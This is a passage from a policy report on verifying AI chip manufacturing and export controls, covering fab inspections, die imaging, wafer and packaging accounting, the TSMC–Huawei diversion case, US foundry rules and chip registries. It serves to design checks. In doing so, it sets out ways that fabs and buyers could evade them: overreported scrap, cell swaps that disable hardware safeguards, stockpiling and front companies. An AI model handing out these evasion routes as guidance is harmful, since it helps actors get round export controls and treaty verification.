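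The fab could still enter a false product code at the start, because a signature shows only who made an entry and whether anyone has changed it since. Fabs also process many wafers they never sell, such as test wafers, trial runs of new designs and experiments to improve yield. An auditor would have to examine these as closely as commercial products, even though they are among the work a fab most wants to keep private.

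Scher and Thiergart include cameras in their scheme for fabs, along with human inspectors, interviews with employees and audits of inventory. A camera can show someone removing a mask from storage when the log doesn't record it. It can also keep a chosen wafer in view on its way to the laboratory, so that nobody swaps it. But no camera can resolve a pattern a few nanometres wide, and wafers in an advanced fab travel in closed boxes on overhead rails. A fab might also replay old footage or work in a blind spot, so inspectors would want to install their own equipment.

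Interviews may reveal more, since a second set of masks or an unrecorded production run would involve many engineers and technicians. Visits without interviews are easier to stage. Avellar and Grunewald warn that on-site inspections can be forged, citing a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro who allegedly conspired to smuggle chips to China. That case concerns finished chips, but fab staff could also stage an inspection if they decide what the visitors see.

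### Imaging a die and comparing it with the layout

The most direct evidence comes from opening a die and looking at it. Security researchers developed this method for a different purpose, detecting hardware Trojans, which are small malicious changes made to a chip between design and delivery. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes the best-known public test, carried out by Endres Puschner and colleagues.

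The team had four chips, made on 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes, and the design files for each. They could not alter the finished chips, so one member made 40 small changes to the design files, and the others searched for mismatches without knowing where they were. They prepared the chips chemically and mechanically, took several thousand electron microscope images of the lowest layers, and lined the images up with the layout. An algorithm then compared each standard cell in the images with the layout. Standard cells are ready-made blocks that each perform a simple logical operation, and designers combine them to build larger circuits.

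The researchers found 37 of the 40 changes. They caught every change on the three older processes and missed three at 28 nanometres. The algorithm also flagged about 500 unaltered cells out of more than 1.5 million, few enough for people to check by hand. Dirt caused some of the difficulty, because a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip. The team expected a clean room and a microscope designed for chips to improve the results.

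Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the same images to test whether better pictures would be enough. They compared cells by the positions of their vias, the small vertical connections that show up as bright dots, and averaged up to 50 examples of each cell type to remove noise. They found all the original changes this way, including the three the first team had missed. But they also found pairs of cells that look the same but do different things. The 28-nanometre library contained five such pairs, the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries one each, and the 65-nanometre library none. Many of the closest matches were opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on and one that inverts it.

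To show what an attacker could do with such pairs, they swapped cells in the layout of a small open-source processor. Two swaps in the 28-nanometre version, or three in the 65-nanometre version, were enough to make the processor treat every program as fully privileged. They did not manufacture the altered designs. They also note that microscopy sensitive to the chemical doping of the silicon could in principle tell apart the cells in some of the matching pairs, though imaging a whole die this way would be expensive.

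Given these results, an auditor enforcing a factory rule could use imaging to identify which product a die is much more reliably than to rule out tampering. Making an AI chip in place of a phone processor changes millions of cells, so the auditor could recognise the substitution from a small part of the die, even with a poor image. But if "authorised" means that a chip must contain a particular safeguard, such as a limit on which other chips it can connect to, a change to two or three cells might disable the safeguard and go undetected under the microscope.

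The experiments also did not test processes as fine as those used for most of the chips a regulator would care about. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that TSMC makes most AI chips on versions of its 5-nanometre process. The Bochum results stop at 28 nanometres, where the errors were already concentrated. It is reasonable to expect that products can still be told apart on finer processes, because structures such as memory blocks and repeated arithmetic units are far bigger than a single cell, but the experiments did not test this.

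Imaging with an electron microscope also destroys the die and takes many hours of skilled work. Dorschel and colleagues report that X-ray methods which leave the chip intact either need a synchrotron, a kind of particle accelerator, or produce less detailed images. An auditor could save money by using dies that failed their electrical tests, since they carry the same pattern as the good ones and the fab would otherwise throw them away. Even a perfect image doesn't show how the finished product will perform, because manufacturers often switch features off after production by blowing tiny fuses, so two identical dies can be sold as products with different performance.

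### Counting wafers

An auditor can also check whether the fab has accounted for all its wafers. Over any period, the number of wafers that enter production should equal the number shipped, scrapped or used for tests, plus any increase in unfinished stock. The method comes from uranium accounting at nuclear plants, and applying it to wafers is an inference. The auditor would need purchase records for blank wafers, counts at the first machine and at the exit, and access to the scrap.

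The obvious way for a fab to hide production is to overreport scrap. A fab that loses 2% of its wafers could report 3% and make undeclared chips on the difference. Requiring it to keep broken and rejected wafers until an inspector has counted them would prevent this. The fab could also buy blank wafers off the books, so *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* proposes monitoring what fabs buy and what leaves them.

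A small discrepancy can represent a lot of computing power. Take a fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month and diverts 1% of them, or 100 wafers, to a forbidden chip as large as the H100. A wafer 300 millimetres across has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, enough for 86 such dies if no space went to waste. But rectangles do not fill a circle. A common approximation for a wafer of diameter d and a die of area A is

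dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

which gives 63 dies for d = 300 and A = 814. If 60% of them work, the diverted wafers produce 100 × 63 × 0.6, or about 3,800 working chips a month and 45,000 a year. The 60% is an assumption, since fabs keep their yields secret, and the chips would still need memory and packaging before anyone could use them.

That is a serious breach by the standards of proposed treaties. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would require monitoring for any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and a single wafer would supply about 38 working dies. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* assumes that a major violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year. The fab in the example would make 10,000 chips in under three months.

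If the rule also caps the number of authorised chips, an auditor would have to follow the dies through electrical testing as well as count wafers, and compare the declared yield with the test machines' results. Suppose all 10,000 wafers carry a permitted AI chip of this size. By reporting a yield of 59% instead of 60%, the fab could keep 6,300 undeclared working chips a month even if every wafer were accounted for.

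The main weakness of a wafer balance is that it reveals only wafers missing from the declared total. If forbidden wafers are counted in that total under a phone chip's product code, the accounts will still balance. To find them, the auditor has to examine a sample.

### How many wafers to examine

If a fraction f of the wafers is unauthorised and the auditor examines n wafers at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For f = 1% and n = 300, this is about 95%. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* uses the same formula to calculate the sample size needed for a chosen probability of detection.

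The 95% figure assumes that every wafer is equally likely to be selected, that the examiner can recognise a forbidden die on sight, and that each wafer carries only one design. Small departures from some of these assumptions do little harm, but small departures from others make the sample almost worthless.

| Situation, with 300 wafers examined | Chance of finding a violation |
|---|---|
| 1% of wafers unauthorised, all assumptions hold | 95% |
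| The examiner recognises only 80% of forbidden dies | 91% |
| Only 0.1% of wafers unauthorised | 26% |
| The auditor opens 12 full boxes of 25 wafers instead of choosing wafers one by one | about 11% |
| The fab keeps the forbidden wafers out of the pool | 0% |

Wafers usually travel in boxes of 25, and a fab would probably run its 100 forbidden wafers together, in 4 boxes out of 400. An auditor who opens 12 full boxes examines 300 wafers but makes only 12 independent choices. Taking one wafer from each of 300 boxes would be far more likely to find a forbidden wafer, but it would interrupt production in many more places.

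If the fab chooses the samples, or has time to move wafers before the auditor arrives, the formula no longer applies. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* recommends inspections at short notice and at random times. It also recommends that data centres and storage sites hold chips for a minimum period before shipping them on, so that they cannot always claim to have just shipped the chip an inspector asks for. It compares this to the IAEA's "mailbox declarations". A fab could similarly send the auditor its full list of wafers each night and keep every wafer on site for a few days. The auditor would draw random numbers only after receiving the list.

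A determined fab could also mix designs on one wafer by changing masks partway through an exposure run. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) describes a foundry that uses a separate mask to alter only a small subset of chips, so destroying and examining a few chips does not show that the rest are unaltered. If wafers could be mixed, the auditor would have to select random dies rather than random wafers. The arithmetic stays the same, but f becomes the share of forbidden dies, which could be much lower than 1%.

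The auditor also has to decide how quickly to detect a violation. Examining 300 wafers every month would mean 3,600 a year for one fab. If the auditor examined 25 a month, the chance of catching a steady 1% diversion would be 22% after one month, 53% after three, and 95% after a year, by which time the fab could have made 45,000 working chips. A sensible compromise would be to check die size and a coarse image on every sampled wafer, and reserve a full comparison with the layout for the few that look wrong.

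### What researchers have proposed for fab inspections

Wasil and colleagues propose sending inspectors to find out how many chips a fab makes and what kind. They note that the machines on site limit what the fab can produce, and that inspectors could estimate its maximum output from the floor area or the number of lithography machines. Like an estimate from spare parts, these figures give an upper limit on the number of chips but do not identify which chips the fab makes. Finding no EUV machines would not rule out AI chips, since Chinese fabs make some without them.

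Wasil and colleagues also suggest examining a sample of chips, possibly midway through production, to confirm that they contain any hardware safeguards an agreement requires. Transistors are easier to inspect at that stage because the upper layers of wiring do not yet cover them. But problems can still arise later in production, so inspectors would have to sample again at the end.

Scher and Thiergart propose inspecting the factory and the chip designs separately. Inspectors in the factory would check that it had the declared capacity and was not making or distributing chips without authorisation. A small group of experts from each country would review the designs and test a few randomly selected chips, under strict rules against leaks. Scher and Thiergart want this review mainly to ensure that nobody has planted a back door in a chip's safeguards, but the same experts could also check products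 against an approved list.

The inspection scheme in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* has more layers. As well as production counters and monitoring of purchases, it includes searches for undeclared machines, checks of the building's layout for secret rooms, and permanent monitoring of the gates. The nuclear term for the layout check is "design information verification", where "design" refers to the building, not the chips. The paper's author does not recommend the scheme as policy. It has no step for identifying an AI chip that the fab has declared as something else.

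The same gap affects proposals to track AI chips from manufacture, because tracking can begin only after someone has recognised a chip as an AI chip. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, propose following every new AI chip through testing and packaging to its installation, and stopping production at any fab where this is impossible.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues extends monitoring back to the fabrication of chips, including high-bandwidth memory, but leaves the methods to an annex that they have not written. They cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which allowed thirteen years of inspections at former missile factories. Inspectors could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. Chips are harder to check as they leave a factory. The 100 diverted wafers in the earlier example would fit into four boxes in the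 back of a car, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell what a chip does from the outside. They think AI chips are easy to distinguish once someone examines the design, because they have large memory capacity and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, but they concede in their definitions that there is no clear line between AI chips and others.

The checks rest on very different amounts of published work:

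| Check | Where the idea comes from | What people have tried |
|---|---|---|
| Register of masks, matched to lithography logs | Inferred from factory practice | Fabs track masks for their own purposes |
| Audit of production-system records | Partly proposed by SEMI and Al Shaikh and colleagues, otherwise inferred | Fabs keep such records to manage production |
| Cameras, interviews and inventory audits | Proposed by Scher and Thiergart | Nuclear inspectors use cameras and audits |
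| Production counters and gate monitoring | Proposed in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* | Inspectors monitored the gates of missile factories |
| Wafer balance | Inferred from nuclear accounting | Fabs count wafers to manage production |
| Random samples of chips | Proposed by Wasil and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart | Nuclear inspectors sample declared material |
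| Imaging compared with the layout | Adapted from research on hardware Trojans | Laboratory tests on chips from 90 to 28 nanometres |

### Trade secrets and the one-year estimate

Scher and Thiergart estimate that fab inspections would take less than a year to design and put in place. They rate the feasibility of inspections as "High", meaning that they know of no major technological obstacle. For this rating, they assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and express low confidence in most of the estimates. Barnett and colleagues, a team that includes Scher, later rated the technological readiness of fab surveillance and inspection as only "Medium", meaning that real-world use would need significant effort. They rated checks that new chips contain the required safeguards as "Low".

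Part of the one-year estimate is believable. Inspectors, cameras and stock counts are familiar tools, and there are few sites to check. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues think only two or three plants can run the TSMC process behind most AI chips. International inspections in Taiwan also have a precedent, despite its unusual legal position. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors to its nuclear sites under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

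Trade secrecy is a much bigger obstacle to checking designs. A fab holds its own secrets, chiefly its recipes and yields, and those of its customers, many of whom compete with one another. The records that would help an auditor most would also be valuable to rivals. Layouts show how a customer built its chip, test results give the yield, and lithography logs show how many wafers each customer ordered. Wasil and colleagues list the threat to intellectual property and the need for highly specialised knowledge among the main limitations of fab inspections. The two problems make each other worse, because many of the people who can read a layout or a fab's logs work for the fab's competitors or may want to later.

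Nuclear inspectors face a milder version of this problem because they can often measure uranium without learning how a company designs its reactor fuel. In a fab, inspectors would have to check the design itself. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* is optimistic about inspections in general, but it warns that examining chip-making machines directly might be technically harder, cause more disruption, and raise stronger concerns about secrecy than examining chips.

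An auditor could limit the damage by comparing the microscope images with the approved layout inside the fab. A computer that both sides had inspected would hold the layout, receive the images and report only whether they matched, so the images would never leave the building. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar arrangement for AI training, in which a data centre trusted by both sides would rerun part of a declared job without revealing the code. For chips, someone would have to build the system, persuade rival governments that it had no back door and show that it worked on the finest processes, and a year seems short for all of that.

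No field trial of these checks in a working advanced fab has been published, so nobody outside the industry can say how often honest fabs would trigger false alarms, how much an inspection would reduce production, or how many inspectors one plant would need. Wasil and colleagues believe that the expertise for fab inspections exists but that regulators still have to decide what standards to require. A government could run a trial without waiting for a treaty. It could pay a fab on its own territory to mix a few wafers of a second design into a run of an ordinary product, then see whether a team of auditors could find them.

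Scher and colleagues offer a ban on new AI chips as the alternative if monitoring proves infeasible, but they note that inspectors would still have to confirm that fabs were making only other kinds of chip or had shut down.

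## Checks on chip designers, packaging plants and deliveries

A foundry that accounts for every mask and wafer can still make forbidden chips, because it may not know who they are for. In the best-known case, dies made by TSMC turned up in AI processors from Huawei, a Chinese technology company under US sanctions.

### How TSMC dies reached Huawei

The United States has restricted Huawei's supply of chips since 2020. The restrictions apply to TSMC, a Taiwanese company, because its fabs use American technology. Sophgo is a Chinese chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining machines. The restrictions did not name Sophgo, and TSMC accepted its orders.

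In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart for its clients, opened one of Huawei's Ascend 910B processors and found a die made by TSMC. TechInsights told TSMC, which alerted the US government. The die matched one TSMC had been making for Sophgo, and TSMC stopped supplying that company. Sophgo said it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly. It remains unclear how the dies got from Sophgo to Huawei.

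Two estimates of the quantity differ, and neither comes from TSMC. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, wrote in March 2025 that government officials put it at more than two million dies, all of which Huawei had by then. A month later Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, told Reuters that TSMC had made almost three million.

Either number would be far too many for a secret production run. At 38 working dies per wafer, as in the earlier example of H100-sized dies, two million dies would have taken about 53,000 wafers. Ascend dies are smaller, so the true number of wafers is probably lower, but TSMC would have counted and invoiced them like any others. A wafer balance would have shown no discrepancy, and the lithography logs would have matched the masks, because the false information was in the customer's account of what the chip was and where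 it was going.

In November 2024, BIS sent TSMC an is-informed letter that stopped it from shipping AI chips made on 7-nanometre or finer processes to Chinese customers, Reuters reported. In January 2025, BIS added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to the Entity List, 14 under China and two under Singapore. TSMC also came under investigation and could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, according to Reuters' sources, cited in Tweakers' *Reuters: TSMC krijgt mogelijk miljard dollar boete*.

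TechInsights, an outside company, exposed the trade by opening a single processor, but only after TSMC had delivered the dies. If a government kept such processors inside its own data centres, a teardown firm might never get one to open.

### Why a foundry can be deceived

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* says foundries have a good view of the designs they make, but US officials are less confident. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry rule, explains that a customer's contract may forbid the foundry from analysing the design file, and that even with the file, the chip's performance can be hard to judge. Many customers also send their dies to another company for packaging, so the foundry never sees the finished product. A customer could order a die that looks modest and have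 a packaging plant build it into a much more powerful product.

Until 2025, foundries' main technical guide was a warning sign in the regulations. If a product had more than 50 billion transistors and contained HBM, the foundry was supposed to assume that it probably needed a licence and investigate. BIS concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the legal performance limit. Foundries had no guidance for checking customers' claims about those chips.

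The limit is based on total processing performance (TPP), a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Since October 2023, the controlled category, numbered 3A090.a, has started at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 for chips with high performance for their area. A foundry cannot determine TPP from a wafer, but it knows which process it used and how big the die is, and the foundry rule relies on those two facts.

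### The presumption in the January 2025 rule

The rule applies to "applicable advanced logic integrated circuits", meaning logic chips made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or finer, or with non-planar transistors. When a foundry or an outside packaging company wants to export one, it must presume that the chip belongs to category 3A090.a and is meant for a data centre, even if it is actually for a television. The exporter has to treat it as an AI chip unless someone the US government trusts rebuts the presumption.

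BIS offered three ways to rebut the presumption. The designer could be approved by BIS or count as authorised. The foundry could package the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, and attest that the finished product was small enough. Or a packaging company on an approved list could give the same attestation.

"Small enough" means fewer than 30 billion transistors in the finished package. Without HBM, the allowance rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later; the rule's preamble gives no figure for 2028. Nobody has to count actual transistors, because the rule defines an approximate count:

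approximated transistor count = transistor density of the process × area of the die

The density is the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre, so a customer cannot lower the count by leaving part of the die empty. Public estimates for a 7-nanometre process are around 90 million. At that density, a die of 450 square millimetres counts as 40.5 billion transistors, which is below the old warning level but above the new limit. Two dies of 200 square millimetres count as 18 billion each and would pass separately, but in one package they add up to 36 billion. A 16-nanometre process has a density of only about 30 million, so even the largest die that a lithography machine can print, about 850 square millimetres, stays under the limit.

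An auditor could repeat this calculation with a ruler and the name of the manufacturing process. The rule depends on who packages the chip because the process is harder to determine from the finished product, as is the number of dies if the package is sealed.

The first approved lists named 33 designers and 24 packaging companies. The designers included NVIDIA, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet, Boeing and Tesla. To join either list, a company has to give officials information about its ownership and record-keeping. Officials also consider its export history and may visit it before deciding. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China cannot join, because BIS thinks they could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

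"Authorised" was a lighter status for designers that BIS had not yet vetted. It was open to companies with headquarters in Taiwan or in countries on two lists of US partners, provided they had no Chinese parent. The designer had to answer a questionnaire about its business, including whether the final destination was a freight company and whether anyone seemed to be paying too much. Each quarter, the foundry had to send BIS these answers and the name and quantity of each controlled chip it had sold to that designer.

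These quarterly reports are the closest thing in US law to a count of AI chips by designer, but a foundry can stop reporting on a designer that BIS has approved. NVIDIA was on the approved list from the first day, so the reports do not cover the biggest orders.

The authorised route was temporary from the start. After 13 April 2026, a designer would have had to apply for approval to qualify, and would have lost its authorised status 180 days after applying. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the April date to 31 December 2026 to give companies more time to apply and officials more time to decide. BIS estimated that the extension would add 20 approved designers.

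In CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, Lin, a former TSMC lawyer, and Harithas think the rule greatly reduced the risk of false descriptions, but doubt that BIS has the capacity to enforce it together with the broader chip controls announced that week. They also point out that the rule makes foundries the main collectors of information about their own customers. This creates the same conflict of interest that machine makers have, since a foundry that asks too many questions may lose the order.

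### What changed in November 2026

Chinese designers could not become approved or authorised, but the January 2025 rule left them a way to keep buying ordinary advanced chips. CSIS advised them to use approved packaging companies outside China, which could attest to the transistor count. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed that option.

| Way to rebut the presumption | From January 2025 | From 19 November 2026 |
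|---|---|---|
| Approved designer | Open to companies that BIS has vetted | Still open |
| Authorised designer | Open to unvetted designers in Taiwan and partner countries | Still open, subject to the deadline for applications |
| Foundry packages the chip and attests to the count | Open whoever designed the chip | Closed to designers in, or owned from, listed countries |
| Approved packaging company attests to the count | Open whoever designed the chip | Closed to designers in, or owned from, listed countries |

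The listed countries are those in three existing export-control groups, which include China, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that foundries have to check a designer's location and its ultimate parent separately. Neither a Singapore office with an American parent nor an American office with a Chinese parent can use the two attestation routes.

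The rule also added a licence requirement to section 744.23, the section that covers supplies to advanced fabs. A foundry or packaging company now needs a licence to transfer a 3A090.a chip anywhere in the world if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised. The change affects friendly countries too. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised, so those without approval faced immediate disruption.

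BIS says the change will let the government oversee companies from certain countries that use advanced production in third countries. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, describes the target more bluntly as Chinese firms that order advanced chips through shell companies abroad, and expects the change to hurt Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging companies.

TSMC reportedly put several shipments on hold within days, for both Chinese and non-Chinese designers, while it checked whether they complied. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) attributes this to Nikkei Asia, and TSMC has not confirmed it. An industry source quoted in The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) said the rule applied to smartphone processors and chips for self-driving cars as well as those for data centres. Nobody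 has published how many shipments were held or for how long.

Under either version, Sophgo would have had more trouble placing its order. In 2025 it would have needed a trusted packager to attest to the transistor count, and a large 7-nanometre die would have failed. Today it would need a licence whatever the size of the die. The remaining weak points are the vetted companies and their ownership records. An approved designer can rebut the presumption with its own statement of the chip's performance, and a front company with a nominee owner in a partner country may look like any other start-up. The US in effect authorises chips through a list of permitted designers. This takes far less work than reviewing every design, but an auditor who relies on the list learns who ordered a chip and has to take the chip's function largely on trust.

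### Packaging as a second count

A check on quantities depends less on anyone's honesty about the design. Most AI chips need processor dies, HBM stacks and advanced packaging, which often come from different companies that keep separate records. If an auditor knows how many dies and HBM stacks go into each chip, the number of finished chips should match the records for all three.

The auditor can draw up the same kind of balance for each component as for wafers. If any units of a component are unaccounted for, the auditor can divide their number by the number used in each chip to find how many undeclared chips they could have supplied.

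A hypothetical chip has two processor dies and eight memory stacks, mounted on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon that connects them. The packaging plant cuts 20 interposers from each wafer, starts the year with no stock and declares that it assembled 100,000 chips, including those that later failed.

| Component | Delivered | Used in declared chips | Counted as stock or scrap | Unexplained | Undeclared chips it could supply |
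|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 240,000 | 200,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| Memory stacks | 936,000 | 800,000 | 16,000 | 120,000 | 15,000 |
| Interposer wafers | 5,800 | 5,000 | 50 | 750 | 15,000 |

Any one of these rows might have an innocent explanation, such as a delivery booked in the wrong month, but three rows that point to the same 15,000 chips are much harder to explain. If the dies alone were missing, the auditor would suspect a hidden stockpile or a second packaging plant that got its memory elsewhere. In the Huawei case, a record like this might have raised the useful question of where more than two million large dies would be packaged with memory.

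Like the wafer balance, this reconciliation is an inference, and the foundry rule does not require it. A packaging company attests to a product's properties, but nobody has to send BIS a running balance of dies, memory and finished chips. Compiling one would require access to the records of companies in several countries, including memory makers in South Korea.

Stockpiling is the simplest way to defeat this check. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei and other Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's HBM before expected US restrictions. Memory bought before the accounts begin would not be recorded as a delivery, so a plant could use it in undeclared chips without leaving a gap in the memory row of the accounts. The accounts would still show missing dies, unless the plant had stockpiled those too. An opening inventory would help only if inspectors could see every warehouse.

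High-bandwidth memory (HBM) can also reach buyers inside other products. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that HBM had reached Huawei in cheap packages, assembled so that the memory could be removed afterwards. A reconciliation that covered only AI chips would miss those packages. The auditor would also have to track HBM in network processors and other products, and ask why a weak chip needed such expensive memory.

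Some AI chips do not use these components. Groq's processors keep their data in memory on the die and need no HBM, and Cerebras makes a processor out of almost an entire wafer. Others use the cheaper memory found in graphics cards. For such designs, the auditor cannot use the memory count, and perhaps not the packaging count either, and must rely on the foundry's figures. From 2027, the foundry rule also allows more transistors in chips without HBM, so the legal limit is looser for some of the designs that are hardest to reconcile. These chips tend to be better suited to running models than to training the largest ones, which makes the weaker checks less harmful.

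The count also depends on how many dies go into each processor. Huawei's later Ascend 910C combines two 910B dies, so two million dies could become two million 910Bs or one million 910Cs. A plant that declared a chip with two dies and shipped some with one could hide the difference unless the auditor opened a sample. An uncertainty of one percentage point in the scrap rate would also leave 1,000 of the 100,000 chips in doubt, unless the plant keeps its rejects for counting.

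### From the packaging plant to the data centre

Once a chip has passed its final test, an auditor can track it individually. Makers already put serial numbers on chips and on the boards and servers that contain them. Koopmanschap and Barten propose a registry that would record each chip's number, owner and location, with a chain of custody connecting the entries from the packaging plant to the server builder, the distributor and the data centre.

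Such a registry works best if both sides report each handover. If a distributor records sending 1,000 chips and the data centre records receiving 940, the auditor knows which delivery to investigate. Two companies that agree on the same false number will pass this test, so inspectors also have to check the chips in person. Suppose an operator declares 20,000 chips but has secretly passed on 400 of them. An inspector who asks to see 150 chips, chosen at random by serial number, has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. As with wafers, the operator must not know the selection in advance.

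A label on a box is easy to copy, so a better registry would use attestation, a signed statement from the chip. The maker stores a secret key in each chip and records a matching public key. The auditor sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it, and the auditor checks the signature with the public key. A valid signature shows that the real chip is present and working, unless someone has extracted its secret key.

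The time the reply takes also limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a chip's reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the auditor's server. That could show that a chip registered in Dublin is not in Shanghai, but not which of two data centres in the same city holds it. A slow network can also make a chip seem farther away than it is.

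Current US reporting is much less detailed. Under the November 2026 rule, exporters can send AI chips to American-owned operators in the five newly listed countries without a licence if they report monthly. According to National Law Review, the reports give the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. That list does not include serial numbers, so BIS could add up the deliveries to Malaysia, for instance, but could not use the reports to tell whether a particular chip found in China had been among them.

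Some licences also depend on shipment totals. A January 2026 BIS policy in the Federal Register allows certain exports of chips such as NVIDIA's H200 to China only if shipments of the product to China and Macau are no more than half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. It also requires a check on every shipment before it leaves the country. A registry would let officials verify the ratio directly instead of relying on the seller's sales figures.

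Even if all its entries were accurate, a registry would miss dies that left the fab under a false product code and processors assembled from undeclared parts. Smugglers can also remove registered chips from their servers and report them as broken, so a registry would need rules for failed chips, such as returning them to their maker or destroying them in front of a witness.

A registry entry may also be accurate while the chips are being used illegally. Holland & Knight reports that BIS now interprets its older control on AI chips "for" a Chinese company to cover a data centre where that company remotely uses more than half of the computing power. The chips can be at their registered address, under their registered owner, while the main user works from another country. The address also doesn't show how the operator has wired the chips together. Ten thousand chips in one building could form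 one cluster or ten, and the registry entries would be identical.

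## Defining a cluster and measuring its size

An auditor has to know which connections count as links to tell one cluster of 10,000 chips from ten clusters of 1,000. A regulator could define a link by its speed, or ignore the wiring and group chips by building or owner. A revoked US order, the November 2026 export rule and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues each define a large group of AI chips. None caps linking itself, but a regulator who wanted a cap would probably start from their wording.

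### Links inside a rack and between racks

AI chips in a large cluster communicate over at least two networks. Inside a rack, short cables and dedicated switches connect the chips so tightly that software can treat them almost as one processor. In NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, each chip can exchange 1.8 terabytes of data per second with the others, according to *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (Yoshizawa, 2026). A slower network of switches connects the racks, using either Ethernet or InfiniBand, a networking standard common in supercomputers.

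*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta built a cluster of 83,000 GB200 chips in five buildings. Meta joins two racks of 36 chips into each fast group of 72. Between groups, each chip has 800 gigabits per second, and the traffic passes through up to three layers of switches. Inside a group, NVIDIA lists 1.8 terabytes per second for each chip, counting both directions. That is 7,200 gigabits per second each way, about nine times the speed between groups.

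A regulator can turn this into a definition by choosing a minimum speed, b. Two chips belong to the same cluster if data can travel between them, through any number of switches, without crossing a connection slower than b. Meta's hardware forms about 1,150 clusters of 72 chips if b is 1,000 gigabits per second per chip, but a single cluster of 83,000 chips if b is 500, assuming the network keeps its full speed between buildings.

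The definition has to add up parallel connections, because ten cables of 10 gigabits per second carry as much as one of 100. It also has to cover every network in the building. Meta's chips, for example, have a second, general-purpose Ethernet network with 200 gigabits per second per chip. If an operator unplugged the main network between two halls, a second network like this could still connect the chips at speeds above the thresholds in the revoked US order (100 gigabits per second) and the draft treaty (25 gigabits per second).

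### Chips, performance, location and ownership

The number of chips is the easiest figure to check, but the same number can represent very different levels of performance from year to year. One GB200 rack has 72 chips and the combined performance of about 164 H100s. A cap of 100 chips would therefore allow the rack but forbid a less powerful cluster of 101 H100s.

Summed performance corrects for this, though it leaves some room for argument about ratings. Executive Order 14110, which the US government issued in October 2023 and revoked in January 2025, set reporting requirements for clusters that exceeded two thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises these as 10^20 operations per second and networking of 100 gigabits per second, both of which a cluster had to exceed. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and twice as many 8-bit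 ones, so 10^20 could mean 101,000 H100s or 51,000. TPP largely removes this ambiguity by multiplying operations by their bit length.

Ratings also differ from what chips deliver in use. Meta found that it got the most from a fixed supply of electricity by buying more chips and running each at about 80% of its maximum power. A regulator would do better to count the full rating, since an operator can raise a power limit in software at any time.

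Location is simple to observe, but using it to define a cluster can cause errors in both directions. Meta's cluster covers five buildings, while three university departments might keep unconnected servers in one building. Ownership appears in contracts and company registers, but it is an even weaker guide to which chips are wired together. An owner may divide its chips among many clusters, and a customer who owns no chips can rent a large cluster.

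### Computing power rented to Chinese companies

The November 2026 rule sets a threshold for the summed performance provided to certain customers, not for the size of a cluster. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the existing chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. An exporter now needs a licence to supply AI chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to covered customers. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

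National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, exceed the threshold of 12 million TPP, as do 95 servers of eight H100s or five GB200 racks. Scher and colleagues rate the H100 at 15,824 TPP, which puts 758 chips just below the threshold and 759 above it. The difference comes from rounding and hardly matters in practice, but a cap stated in TPP would need an official rating for every product.

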